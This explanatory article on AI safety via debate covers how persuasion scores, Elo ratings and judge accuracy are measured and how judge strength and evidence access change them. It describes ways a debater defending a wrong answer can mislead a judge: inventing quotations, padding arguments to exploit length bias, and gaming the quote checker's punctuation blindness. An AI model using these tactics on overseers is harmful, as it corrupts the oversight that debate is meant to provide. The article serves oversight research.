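# How the choice of judge and the judge's access to evidence change measured persuasiveness in AI debates

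## What a persuasion score is and how debate experiments produce it

In an AI debate, two language models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge (a person or another language model) reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers call a debater persuasive when judges tend to pick the answer it argued for. A persuasion score is any number researchers calculate from those picks, such as the share of debates a model wins, a rating like those used in chess, or the change in what the judge believed.

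*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers are too complicated to check directly. Two agents each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper left to be tested by experiment in each setting. In the paper's own small trial, two agents revealed pixels from images of handwritten digits to a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Winning was meant as a training signal, but later experimenters had language models play the game and began to treat the record of who won as a measurement of the debaters.

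### One debate, from question to verdict

Many of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Some annotators answered with unlimited time, while others had 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text. The HARD subset contains the questions, about half of the total, that most of the time-limited annotators got wrong. People who read the whole text still get 89% of them right. Annotators also marked the best "distractor", the most tempting wrong option, which is useful for debate because a debater has to defend a wrong answer.

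In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used these questions to build a setup that later experiments reuse. They chose science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges were unlikely to know them. They kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly, and cut the four options to two: the correct answer and the best distractor. Only the debaters read the story, so it serves as the hidden passage.

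One of their questions asks who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour, and the two go on a hike. In answer A, which is correct, they look for radioactive rock, find none and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. The debate goes as follows.

1. The experimenters give each debater one answer, the full story and near-identical instructions, which do not reveal whose answer is correct.
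2. In round one both debaters write an opening of at most 150 words without seeing the other's. Debater A quotes Eddie's hope of finding uranium and a line about searching all morning. Debater B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive.
3. In round two each reads the other's opening and attacks it. Debater A points out that Eddie gives his explanation at dinner, with Teena's mother present, well after the hike. Debater B quotes more of the physics lesson.
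4. In round three Debater A presses the point about timing. Debater B falls back on the claim that Teena keeps learning throughout the story.
5. The judge reads the transcript, in which software has marked the quotations that match the story word for word, and gives a verdict.

The judge here was a person, who chose A with 85% confidence. The win rate counts this as one win for Debater A and ignores the judge's confidence. In another debate, about what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier, the judge could not work out who had spoken a quoted line and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, the lowest the form allowed for a chosen answer. That still counted as a full win for the debater defending the wrong answer.

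Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it between rounds. Khan and colleagues let consultants write 300 words a turn and each debater 150, so that judges read about the same amount in both setups. They also ran every consultancy question with a consultant arguing for the correct answer and with one arguing for the incorrect answer, since otherwise a judge could do well by always believing the consultant.

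Without an opposing debater, a judge may never see the evidence against the consultant's answer. One consultancy concerned a man called Haron Gorka, whom nobody in town has heard of. The consultant argued that he was using a false name. In fact he is an interstellar visitor, and the story contains a line about centuries of travel between star systems. The consultant never quoted that line, though an opponent would have had every reason to. The judge raised the possibility of a visitor, asked for evidence about the name without success, and chose the false name at 55% confidence.

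### From verdicts to win rates and ratings

The win rate is the simplest persuasion score. For debaters D₁ and D₂, a judge J and a set of N questions:

win rate of D₁ = (questions on which J picks D₁'s answer) / N

Some answers are easier to defend than others, and a debater who happens to hold the easy ones will win for reasons unrelated to skill. So the experimenters run each pair of debaters again with the answers swapped and average the two results. In an invented example, a debater wins 70% of debates with its first set of answers and 44% after the swap, for an average win rate of 57%. The 70% alone would have made a slight advantage look large. Khan and colleagues define D₁ as more persuasive than D₂ if D₁'s average win rate exceeds 50%. Swapping who speaks first is a separate precaution.

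A win rate covers a single pairing, and pairings multiply quickly. Twenty debaters make 190 pairs. Khan and colleagues ran 40 of them, using a Swiss tournament, in which each round matches debaters with similar records so far. Each pair argued 291 questions from both sides. These were cross-play debates, meaning debates between different debaters. To put all twenty on one scale, the researchers fitted Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each debater gets one number E, and the difference between two numbers predicts the win rate:

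expected win rate of D₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues assigned a rating of zero to Claude 2.1 writing a single argument per turn.

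On that scale GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 when it wrote sixteen candidate arguments per turn and a second model chose the most persuasive. Claude 2.1 choosing from four candidates had 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from sixteen had −60. The first of these against the second is a difference of 62 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−62/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.70) ≈ 59%

Claude 2.1's rating is 139 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo's, which gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 69%. GPT-4-Turbo's rating is 201 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo's, for an expected win rate of about 76%. All three models date from 2023, so their ratings illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how persuasive current models are.

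The 76% follows from the other two figures, whether or not the two models ever debated each other. Odds of 1.43 to 1 and 2.23 to 1 multiply to about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of winning. Because each debater has only one rating, the formula can't show whether GPT-3.5-Turbo is unusually good at beating GPT-4-Turbo in particular. If it were, the resulting error would be spread across all the debaters' ratings. Khan and colleagues checked their rating system against TrueSkill, another method of rating players, and got the same ranking. This supports their choice of formula, but it is weaker support for using one number per debater, because TrueSkill in its basic form makes the same assumption.

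### Judge accuracy is a different quantity

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Unlike the scores described so far, it requires someone to know the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it in self-play, where two copies of the same debater argue against each other. Because both sides are equally skilled, accuracy measures whether arguing for the correct answer helps. For consultancy, they average the judge's accuracy over consultants arguing for correct and incorrect answers.

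It is tempting to assume that persuasive debaters make for well-informed judges, or the reverse. Neither follows from the definitions. In this invented example debater X is far more persuasive than debater Y:

| Who argues | Debates | Judge picks X's answer | Judge picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for the correct answer, Y for the incorrect | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| X for the incorrect answer, Y for the correct | 100 | 80 | 20 |
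| X against a copy of X | 100 | n/a | 52 |
| Y against a copy of Y | 100 | n/a | 67 |

Debater X wins 170 of its 200 debates with Y, a win rate of 85%. But when two copies of X debate each other, the judge is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The judge would learn more from two copies of Y, the weaker debater. X's win rate is high because it argues for false answers almost as well as for true ones.

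To make this visible, Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two ratings, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the incorrect answer. The formula is the same, but it now compares D₁'s rating for the correct answer with D₂'s rating for the incorrect answer. In self-play, both ratings belong to the same debater, so the predicted judge accuracy depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 200 points predicts 76% accuracy. In the table, X has a gap of about 14 points and Y has a gap of about 120.

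The actual tournament results were the opposite of those in the table. Debaters had higher ratings when arguing the correct answer, the gap widened as their overall rating rose, and judges of the more persuasive debaters were more accurate. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar pattern when they evolved debating instructions for a small model. Rating and judge accuracy had a correlation of 0.89, but the run had only ten questions, so this is weak evidence. Both results come from debates on QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. In consultancy with the same stories, Khan and colleagues saw judge accuracy fall as consultants became more persuasive. At the extreme, a consultant who always wins also wins every time it argues the incorrect answer, which leaves the judge at 50% accuracy.

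Accuracy can also mislead. The models in that experiment often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when instructed not to. If a debater concedes every time it is assigned the wrong answer, the judge can reach 100% accuracy just by noticing who conceded, so the result shows nothing about debate. Such a debater loses about half its debates, which lowers its Elo rating. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their debaters' instructions for Elo rating and checked accuracy afterwards.

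### What separates the debaters from the judge

A verdict means different things depending on what the debaters have that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

- **Information asymmetry:** the debaters can read evidence that the judge cannot, as with the hidden story. All of them may be the same model. The comparison is consultancy.
- **Capability asymmetry:** the debaters are stronger models than the judge, whatever each can read. The comparison is the judge's own accuracy when it answers alone.
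- **Neither:** the same model argues and judges, with the same text in view. The comparison is again that model answering alone.

In the researchers' early trials, debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When GPT-4 filled every role, debate did worse than the model's best unaided method on nine of ten benchmarks. When GPT-4 argued before the weaker Claude 2, the judge did no better than without any arguments. The researchers explain the first result by saying that a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the transcript. If so, a debater's win under those conditions is weak evidence of persuasion, because the judge may have picked the same answer anyway.

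Experiments with newer models only partly reproduce the negative result for capability asymmetry. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge and used programming problems and logic puzzles. They tested five pairings of debater and judge, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. One debater proposes a solution, and a critic comments on it and may agree. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of the pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two.

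Those points are points of macro-F1, because plain accuracy would have misled them. Take a proposer who is right on 74 problems out of 100. A judge that accepts every solution without reading it has an accuracy of 74%. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on recognising correct solutions and on recognising incorrect ones, then averages the two. The same lazy judge gets about 85% and 0%, so 42%. (In a two-answer debate with answers in random positions the problem is milder, since always choosing the first answer yields only 50%.)

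Khan and colleagues therefore write a win rate as a function of both debaters and the judge, over a given set of questions. A persuasion score depends on the debater, the opponent, the judge and the setup. Changing only the judge changes the win rates, even when the transcripts are identical. This is easy to forget with Elo ratings because they give each debater a single number, but that number still depends on which opponents entered the tournament and who judged it.

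In recent work, similar-looking ratings can measure different things. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses Khan and colleagues' win rate but rates each debater separately for arguing for and against its own prior opinion. It also notes that such scores depend entirely on the judge's decision, and therefore on the judge's prior beliefs. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Elo, to rank the same 22 debaters (13 people and nine model variants) twice. One ranking uses automated verdicts on whole debates, and the other uses human judgements of four-turn excerpts. Reedi and colleagues use the Elo formula to measure something other than persuasion. In their "truth Elo", two debating strategies form a team that plays against the question and gains points when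 the judge answers correctly.

In *ARGUS* (2026), a system for generating arguments, GPT-5.4 scores two arguments from 0 to 10, and the higher-scoring one wins only if it leads by more than half a point. Elo leads there and in the tournament of Khan and colleagues are calculated with the same kind of formula, but there is no reason to expect a 60-point lead to mean the same amount of persuasion in both.

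## Choosing a weak or a strong judging model

Khan and colleagues measured how much the judge alone changes the scores in their tournament of 20 debaters. GPT-4-Turbo judged the 40 matches during the tournament, and the researchers later had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest judge, meaning it picked the correct answer most often, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was the weakest.

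### The same transcripts under three judges

The table gives the win rate of the first-named debater in four of the matches. "Best of 8" means GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive of eight candidate arguments. A "revising" debater rewrote its argument after reading another model's criticism.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (revising) v. GPT-3.5-Turbo (single draft) | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |
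| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32) v. GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16) v. Claude 2.1 (single draft) | 42.3% | 49.7% | 52.7% |
| Claude 2.1 (best of 4, revising) v. Claude 2.1 (best of 8) | 49.1% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

The lead in the top row equals 323 Elo points under GPT-4-Turbo, 227 under Claude 2.1 and 151 under GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over all 40 matches, win rates differed from 50% by an average of 9.4 percentage points under GPT-4-Turbo, 7.5 under Claude 2.1 and 5.1 under GPT-3.5-Turbo. If anything, these averages understate the difference between judges, because the tournament paired debaters with similar records under GPT-4-Turbo, which should have kept that judge's win rates close to 50%.

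The fitted ratings follow the same pattern, with a wider range under stronger judges. The rating of 141 for GPT-4-Turbo choosing from sixteen candidates covers all three judges, and using any one judge alone would probably have produced a different rating.

The debaters' order changed less between judges than the gaps between them did. All three judges put the same three versions of GPT-4-Turbo in the top three places and the same four versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo in the bottom four. The middle places changed more. The Claude 2.1 debater that chose from sixteen candidates came fourth under GPT-4-Turbo, seventh under Claude 2.1 and eighth under GPT-3.5-Turbo. The GPT-4-Turbo debater that chose from four candidates and then revised came eighth under GPT-4-Turbo, fifth under Claude 2.1 and fourth under GPT-3.5-Turbo.

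With all three judges, debaters had an advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and verdicts tended to be more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated. GPT-4-Turbo was still the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill. In this experiment, a weak judge was therefore good enough to find the direction of an effect but not its size.

### What guessing does to a rating

A simple mechanism would produce this kind of narrowing. Suppose a judge decides some debates on the arguments and picks at random in the rest, and let g be the share of debates in which it guesses. Then

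measured win rate = (1 − g) × underlying win rate + g × 50%

where the underlying win rate is the one the judge would produce if it never guessed. Take a debater with a 200-point Elo lead, which means an underlying win rate of 76%, and a judge that guesses half the time:

0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 50% = 63%

Converting 63% back into Elo gives 400 × log₁₀(63/37), or about 92 points. More than half of the lead has disappeared.

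Larger leads shrink even more. A debater who would otherwise win every debate wins only 75% of them before this judge. That corresponds to a lead of 191 points, the largest a debater can have over an opponent it meets directly.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, win rates were on average 54% as far from an even split as with GPT-4-Turbo. A judge would get roughly that result by guessing in 46% of debates and agreeing with GPT-4-Turbo in the rest. Nobody measured how often GPT-3.5-Turbo guessed, and 46% is only a rough estimate, partly because GPT-4-Turbo must have guessed sometimes too.

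Guessing can't explain everything, because the formula pulls every win rate towards 50% and takes none of them past it. A debater with an underlying win rate of 51% still wins 50.5% of the time before a judge who guesses half the time. Given enough debates, guessing can't change who wins a match, and it can't change the order of debaters who faced the same opponents. (Elo ratings allow a small exception when most pairs never meet. With half the verdicts random, a single 400-point gap shrinks to 151 points, but two successive gaps of 190 points shrink to 177 in total. Two debaters with close ratings could therefore swap places.)

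Apart from that exception, a change in rank comes from either sampling error or a real difference in what persuades each judge. Each match had 582 debates, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge disagreed with the GPT-4-Turbo judge about the winner of six matches, and the Claude 2.1 judge did so in two. Some of these disagreements are surely due to chance. In one match between two versions of GPT-4-Turbo, for example, the win rate moved from 50.5% to 49.7%.

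Chance explains the bottom row of the table less well. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts put the two versions of Claude 2.1 almost level, and random guessing by GPT-3.5-Turbo would have done the same. Instead, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the revising version 56%, about three standard errors from an even split. One such result among 40 matches might still be luck, but the changes in rank also follow a pattern. Under both other judges, the two revising versions of GPT-4-Turbo moved up, and all three versions of Claude 2.1 that chose from several candidates without revising moved down. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because GPT-4-Turbo had picked the winning candidates, so the arguments suited its preferences better than those of the other two judges.

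Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge should improve accuracy if some of its errors are random. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, three votes raised accuracy in debate by 4 percentage points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. A judge that is consistently misled by a consultant will give the same wrong verdict when asked again.

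Other ways of improving a judge worked better on models that already judged well. Four example debates with their correct verdicts raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points but made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from debates between people did bring it level with Claude 2.1, but only when the researchers trained it to output the letter of the correct answer. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy.

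### Longer debates and longer arguments

The effect of the number of rounds depends on the judge. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with copies of GPT-4-Turbo arguing both sides. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. The model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The researchers still used three, because a debater needs that many to open, criticize its opponent and answer the opponent's criticism.

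When both debaters are copies of one model, a fall in accuracy means that the debater with the incorrect answer is winning more often. There are at least two possible reasons. The judge may lose track of a long transcript and guess more, or it may find the later arguments for the incorrect answer more convincing. Guessing can only pull accuracy down to 50%, so accuracy below that level would suggest the second reason. When GPT-4-Turbo scored candidate arguments one at a time, its scores for the incorrect debater fell as the rounds went on, so it showed no sign of finding the later arguments more convincing.

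In consultancy, extra rounds had the opposite effect and raised accuracy. Consultants became less persuasive whichever answer they defended, possibly because the judge had asked more questions and become less likely to agree. Adding rounds to both formats may therefore shrink debate's advantage over consultancy even if the models stay the same.

Stronger judges can also be biased. Khan and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-4-Turbo debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, then ran a tournament among the six combinations of debater and length. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, ratings rose noticeably with length. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards long arguments. The tournament alone can't rule out that the longer arguments contained more useful evidence, but the researchers had also seen judges favour long arguments of lower quality.

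When the researchers tested revision, debaters who revised their arguments after criticism won more often. Their arguments had also grown much longer, so it was unclear whether the judge was rewarding better arguments or longer ones. To control for length, the researchers asked for arguments of 100 words and rejected any shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Without such a limit, a model that writes more can get a higher persuasion score from arguments of the same quality.

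### Ratings from two Gemini judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debaters on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, science and logic as well as reading comprehension. The five debaters were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four candidate arguments. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings. Khan and colleagues ran more debates than this for a single match, so these ratings are less precise.

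Stronger models tended to have higher ratings, and every debater did better when it argued for the correct answer. Unlike in the earlier tournament, this advantage did not clearly grow with a debater's rating. Ratings also had little connection to judge accuracy overall. On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were rated higher. On the other questions, ratings and judge accuracy both varied less between debaters. Choosing the best of four candidate arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues take these results as weakly encouraging for debate, and suspect that the stronger link between ratings and accuracy in the earlier study may not extend far beyond QuALITY.

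They then repeated the ratings with Gemini Pro 1.0, a weaker judge. They describe the results as somewhat similar, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better. If the weaker judge guessed more often, that would narrow the gaps between debaters and help the weakest, but Gemini Pro 1.0 may also have rated something about Gemma 7B's arguments highly. The two explanations are hard to separate without looking at individual matches.

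Both Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest. The researchers speculate that judges prefer arguments from their own family of models. Khan and colleagues looked for a similar preference and found no clear sign of it. With Claude 2.1 as the judge, several Claude debaters moved down the ranking. Still, if a tournament's judge is related to only some of the debaters, that is a possible source of error that more debates won't remove.

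Kenton and colleagues also tested whether judges of different strengths benefit from reading a debate between two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma 7B was no more accurate with a debate than when it answered alone on questions about an article it couldn't see, and it was less accurate with a debate on text questions without an article. On the questions without an article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant gain, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse than when it answered alone. So a judge can be too weak to use the arguments or strong enough not to need them. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference in this study.

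### When a weaker judge gains from debate

Elasky and colleagues' experiments with more recent models show more clearly where a judge becomes too weak. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. The critic first decided whether to agree with the proposed solution, and then both debaters made two rounds of speeches. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from coloured grids and applying it to a new one.

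In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added three sets of mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of task and models. The scores below are macro-F1 multiplied by 100. "Solution only" means the judge sees the proposed solution but no speeches. Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba, and gpt-oss is a pair of open models from OpenAI. The numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters.

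| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
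| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The researchers count five of the eight as successes for debate over consultancy. The exceptions are gpt-oss on code and the smaller Qwen pair on both code and mathematics. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B did better with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well when given only the solution. The consultant's speeches had made it agree too readily, and debate's advantage came only from avoiding that harm. Qwen3-4B scored lower on mathematics after a debate than with no speeches.

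Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge must be above some level of capability to gain from debate, but they don't put a number on it. On code, Qwen3.5-35B solves 65% of the problems by itself and gained from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solves 59%, Qwen3-4B solves 52%, and neither gained. The level depends on the task, since Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and still gained 14 points over consultancy. Because of this, and because the researchers inferred the level from which judges gained, we can't yet use it to predict much about a new judge on a new task.

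They also propose a more specific condition, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They check this by comparing the verdict of a judge who has seen only the solution with the critic's decision to agree or disagree. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better. In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better, and the judge's score after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's.

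The same condition explains a result from Elasky and colleagues, who kept the code transcripts from Qwen3.5-122B and replaced only the judge. The original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 69.2 with consultancy and 83.3 with debate, while Qwen3.5-122B scored 80.5 and 83.7 on the same transcripts. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3, almost entirely because the new judge could spot bad solutions without a critic. The judge's prompt also mattered. Simplifying the original judge's instructions cut debate's advantage from 14 points to 7. Those instructions had told it to distrust the proposer and work through an example before deciding, which seems to have led it to invent faulty counterexamples in some debates.

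How the judge uses the criticism also matters. The researchers scored samples of the judges' written reasoning on whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. Among correct verdicts in the five code and logic pairings, the judges that gained from debate checked the solution themselves at least 91% of the time when they read a full debate. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These two judges tended to summarize what the critic had said.

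The later results make that distinction less clear. Qwen3.5-35B, the only judge that gained on code, had a recall (the share of cases it caught out of those it should have caught) of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop probably comes from critics making their mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of what looks like judging is "likely just rubber stamping". A judge can write out a check of the solution and still follow the critic. If so, the judge's accuracy depends on the critic being right, and a critic could win the judge's agreement without making good arguments.

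One of two objections raised by a commenter on their results was that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so part of debate's advantage could be an artefact of the metric. The researchers replied that, for Qwen3.5-35B on code, random judges with its approval rates would score 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy, a difference of about 1 point, while the actual difference was 14. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful combinations, by between 2.5 and 10.9 points. This seems a good answer to the objection.

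The commenter also objected that a critic that is free to agree isn't really an opponent, which makes the setup closer to a grader with an assistant than to a debate. The researchers accept that their format isn't adversarial. This limits what the results can show about persuasiveness, because no model in these experiments has to argue for an answer it didn't choose. All the judges came from the same model family as their critics and may share their blind spots.

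### How to tell that a judge is too weak

The clearest sign that a judge is too weak is that it can't distinguish debaters who are known to differ. To test this, an experimenter can pair a model that writes a single draft with the same model using the best of sixteen. In the tournament of Khan and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen candidates beat its own single drafts 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 73% when Claude 2.1 judged and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. If the win rate for such a pair is close to 50%, a stronger judge should read the same transcripts. A wider gap under the stronger judge suggests that the first judge missed a difference between the debaters. It's best if neither judge also selected the best drafts. GPT-4-Turbo selected them in this tournament, which probably made the gap look larger when it was also the judge.

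Repeating the verdicts gives a rough estimate of how often a judge guesses. A judge that guesses half the time and is otherwise consistent will base both verdicts on the arguments in a quarter of debates. In the other three quarters, its verdicts will agree half the time by chance, so it agrees with itself in 62.5% of debates. The test requires some randomness in the judge's output. At temperature zero, which Khan and colleagues used, a model will usually repeat even an arbitrary verdict. The test also misses errors that a judge makes consistently, such as always favouring the answer labelled A.

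Where the correct answers are known, the experimenter can check whether the judge is more accurate after a debate than alone. Gemma 7B was not more accurate on any type of question it judged, because it was too weak to benefit from debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did not improve on the questions without an article, but because it was already accurate alone. A lack of improvement therefore has to be interpreted in light of the judge's initial accuracy. Another warning sign is accuracy that falls as the debate gets longer, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did after the second round.

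Elasky and colleagues recommend a check before running any debate. The experimenter gives the critic and the judge the same set of proposed solutions, asks each which ones are correct, and compares their scores. If the critic doesn't score clearly higher, its arguments can do little to improve the judge's accuracy. On code, this check would have flagged both gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, but the researchers derived the rule from those same results and haven't yet tested it on judges and critics from different families.

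## Deciding what evidence the judge may see

In reading-comprehension debates, a judge who hasn't read the story depends on the debaters for all information about it. Experimenters can increase or reduce this dependence, which affects both how often the judge is right and how far apart the debaters' scores are. These experiments use four main levels of access: the question and its two answers alone, the debaters' arguments, arguments with verified quotes, and the full text.

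### What a debater can get away with

A naive judge sees only the question and the answers, so its accuracy serves as a baseline without any persuasion from debaters. Khan and colleagues used it partly to check whether the judging models had been trained on the stories. As a naive judge, GPT-4-Turbo was right about 48% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy of 70% would suggest that the judge could identify the correct answers from memory or from their wording.

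A judge who reads arguments without checked quotations can't tell a real event in the story from an invented one. A debater with the incorrect answer can make up a version of the story that makes it correct. The opponent can object, but the judge has only one debater's word against the other's.

Verified quotes make it harder for debaters to invent quotations. The debater puts tags around each quotation, and software searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

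The software checks only the words. A match doesn't show who is speaking, whether the speaker is lying or what the next sentence says. Because the software ignores punctuation, a debater could present a character's question as a statement.

Genuine quotations can also support opposite answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gives an example about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect one is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same scene, in which the machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The writer with the incorrect answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The other writer replied that the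 story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that something is absent from a story.

A judge with the full text can check such a claim, but debaters can still direct the judge's attention to some passages and away from others, and argue about questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood.

The quote checker also affects which debaters win. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were verified, while weaker debaters more often invented theirs. Models also used more verified quotes when they chose the best of several candidate arguments than when they wrote a single draft. A rating from this setup therefore depends partly on how accurately a model copies text. If a debater loses often and many of its quotes are unverified, its low score may reflect inaccurate copying more than weak arguments.

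### How much of the gap a debate closes

Khan and colleagues measured both ends of the scale with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The expert judge, which read the whole story, was right 92.5% of the time, compared with about 48% for the naive judge. After a debate with verified quotes, the judge was right 75.6% of the time. The share of the gap recovered puts the three figures together:

share recovered = (accuracy after debate − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

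(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 62%

The judge's accuracy after consultancy was 54%, which recovers only about 13% of the gap.

The same figures mean that debaters who argued for incorrect answers won 24.4% of their self-play debates, since every wrong verdict is a win for one of them. When the same judging model could read the story, it chose the incorrect answer only 7.5% of the time. The difference of about 17 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much these debaters gained because the judge had not read the story.

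The share recovered is sensitive to both baselines. The 48% is probably chance with some noise, and using 50% instead changes the share to 60%. The problem is larger for the human judges in the same study, who were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time as naive judges. The researchers didn't test people with the full text, so they used the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues reported for the HARD questions, which gives a share of 97%. But they expected the true accuracy to be higher, because they had kept only questions that every untimed annotator answered correctly. If people with the text would score 100%, the share falls to 70%.

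The formula also becomes unstable when a judge is almost as accurate without the text as with it. If naive accuracy is 85% and expert accuracy is 90%, a one-point change in accuracy after debate moves the share by 20 points. Reporting all three accuracies along with the share is safer.

### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy in three versions to find out what the quotes contributed: arguments only, quotes only, and both. GPT-4-Turbo filled every role, and the debaters and consultants chose the best of sixteen candidates. Judges were most accurate with quotes only, much less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments only.

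The researchers explain the first result by saying that a model defending an incorrect answer can lie more easily without quotes. The second result is more surprising, because the judge's verdicts got worse when it could read arguments as well as quotes. Both debaters could now explain their quotes, but this helped the one defending the incorrect answer more. A plausible reason is that a passage supporting the correct answer often needs much less explanation than one that only seems to support the incorrect answer.

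Khan and colleagues still used quotes and arguments together in their main experiments, because people find that format more natural to read. The format also suits measuring persuasiveness, because a debater limited to quotes can show skill only in choosing evidence. It needs to write arguments to show how well it can frame that evidence, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by persuasion.

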